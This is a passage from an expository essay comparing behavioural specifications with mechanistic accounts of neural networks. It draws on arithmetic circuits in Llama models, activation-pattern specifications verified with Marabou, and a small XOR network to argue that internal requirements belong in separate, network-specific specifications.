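The replacements changed the answer in exactly this way only some of the time. For addition in Llama 3 8B, the rates were 51% for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. Across three models and both addition and subtraction, they ranged from 7.5% to 68.5%. When an intervention shifted the model's prediction, it mostly favoured the expected answer over other mixtures of the two sums, which supports the idea that the groups are fairly separate. But the groups are large, and in Llama 3 8B about 60% of the MLP neurons in an average layer belonged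 to one of the digit circuits.

The main tests also avoided carries, so each digit of the answer depended only on the digits in its own column. A method that treats each column independently could therefore pass them, but it would fail on 36 + 59, where the ones column carries into the tens. Baeumel and colleagues report in a supplementary experiment that additions with carries use the same mechanisms.

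Their account and Anthropic's don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different models. If both described the same model, checking that its sums are right couldn't distinguish them, but replacing the estimate of the sum's size might. On the two-path account, this replacement should be able to change the tens and hundreds digits together, while the digit account predicts that each can change alone.

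Knowing the method can still help predict outputs that nobody has checked. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* describes how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that such a general circuit supports trust in answers to unseen questions, as long as the model keeps using it. The circuit shared by numbers and months is structure that the input-output specification lacks, but it also implies something about outputs, since damage to the part that adds 8 and 6 should cause errors in both number and month problems.

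Here are the claims so far, sorted by whether a specification of inputs and outputs could express them:

| Claim | Expressible? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Input 11 gives 0 | Yes | It concerns one run |
| The output doesn't depend on the secret | Yes | It compares runs |
| A rare phrase changes the answer | Yes | It concerns particular inputs and outputs |
| The network has two hidden units | No | A four-unit network can have the same table |
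| The last step can tell 01 from 10 | No | The two XOR networks differ on it |
| The model adds by two parallel paths | No | The schoolbook method gives the same sums |
| The model describes its method correctly | No | A model with another method could write the same words |

### Specifications that mention activations

A specification can express some of the claims in the last four rows if it has terms for the inside of the network. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, tried something like this for image classifiers. The usual specifications require a network to give every image very close to a labelled example the same label as that example. But two real images of the same digit differ by much more than this, and specifications built around the training images covered none of the test images.

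They instead used neural activation patterns, which list some neurons that must be active and others that must be inactive. The pattern for the digit 1 requires neurons to be active if they were active on at least 99% of the training images of 1s, and inactive if they were active on at most 1%. They then used the verifier Marabou to prove that the network labels every possible input with this pattern as a 1. Of the 1,135 test images of 1s, 959 (84%) have the pattern.

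Choosing only neurons that behave the same way on all the training images gives a looser pattern, which 1,124 of the test images match. But some altered images that the network labels as other digits also match it. A useful pattern has to include most real images and still be strict enough for the proof to succeed.

In the original XOR network, "h1 active and h2 inactive" holds for exactly the inputs 01 and 10, and the output for both is 1. If the inputs can be any numbers, the pattern holds whenever x + y is above 0 and at most 1. That includes (0.1, 0.1), where the output is 0.2 and counts as 0, so a verifier would reject the claim that every input with this pattern gives 1.

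The example also shows that a requirement can mention neurons without restricting the mechanism. "Every input with the pattern gives 1" uses the neurons only to pick out a set of inputs. For this network, it is equivalent to "every input with x + y above 0 and at most 1 gives 1", which a specification with ordinary arithmetic can state. But "h2 is active on 11 and on no other input" does restrict the mechanism. It was added structure relative to H₄, but it becomes a checkable requirement once the specification has a term for h2.

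### Why such a specification belongs to one network

If we swap the two hidden units of the XOR network, along with their connections, the network still computes the same function. But the second unit is now ReLU(x + y), which is active on 01, 10 and 11, so the requirement on h2 fails. Retraining a network can change its neurons' roles in the same way. Geng, Le and colleagues deliberately build their specifications on the learned model, because defining a handwritten 1 in terms of pixels is about as hard as programming the classifier by hand.

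One could instead require that some hidden unit be active only on input 11, which allows the units to exchange roles. But in a larger network, someone has to decide whether a combination of neurons counts as a unit and which functions of their activations are allowed. If these functions are unrestricted, such a requirement may rule out little, as Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows.

A larger vocabulary also makes faithfulness harder. If we add a term for whether h2 is active on each of the four inputs, there are 16 × 16 = 256 combinations of an output table and an activity pattern. A specification that fixes only the XOR outputs allows 16 of these, while the network's full theory allows one. The theory was a faithful refinement of H₄, but it is no longer faithful because it now adds facts about h2. To make it faithful again, the specification would have to include whether h2 is active on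 each input, which would copy part of the network.

A pattern taken from a network also cannot show that the network is right. If the network had learned to label 7s as 1s, some 7s would fit its typical pattern for the label 1, and the verifier could still prove that every input with that pattern gets the label 1.

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, look for activation patterns with as few neurons as possible. One of their examples is an aircraft collision-avoidance network. For one kind of head-on encounter, small neighbourhoods around three reference points covered 4.2% of the region where the network advises a weak left turn. A pattern learned from the whole region covered 26.4%, and removing unnecessary neurons raised this to 32.4%. For VGG-19, a much larger image network, they could estimate which neurons matter, but formally verifying the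 result remained impractical. *AutoSpec* (2024) treats activation patterns as an early attempt to generate specifications automatically and notes that verification still relies mostly on handwritten ones.

### Keeping requirements behavioural

The traditional view in formal methods is that a specification should describe what a system does and leave the developer to decide how. Jaeger and Hardin warn against making refinement too strict, since a relation that accepted only identical code would be useless. Philipps and Rumpe follow the same principle when they tolerate unnoticed feedback loops.

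This view has some force for networks, because a behavioural specification still applies after retraining and allows a better mechanism to replace a worse one. If a specification required a model to add by carrying, Claude 3.5 Haiku would fail it even if it got every sum right. Concern about how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs is also about outputs, and the natural remedy is a specification that covers more inputs.

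But nobody can test all those inputs, and a mechanistic account may provide evidence about the untested ones. This is a reason to study mechanisms, but it doesn't justify putting them in the specification, because engineers can use an account of h2 to argue that the outputs are right without requiring any future network to have an h2.

A few needs do concern the network's internals. A condition on outputs can't ensure that a model describes its own method correctly, as the addition example shows. It also can't ensure that a monitor reading h2 will keep working, because a retrained network could give all the same answers while h2 did something else. In such cases it makes sense to keep the internal requirements in a separate specification written for one particular network. After retraining, the behavioural specification still applies unchanged, but the engineer has to recheck the internal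 one and may have to rewrite it.
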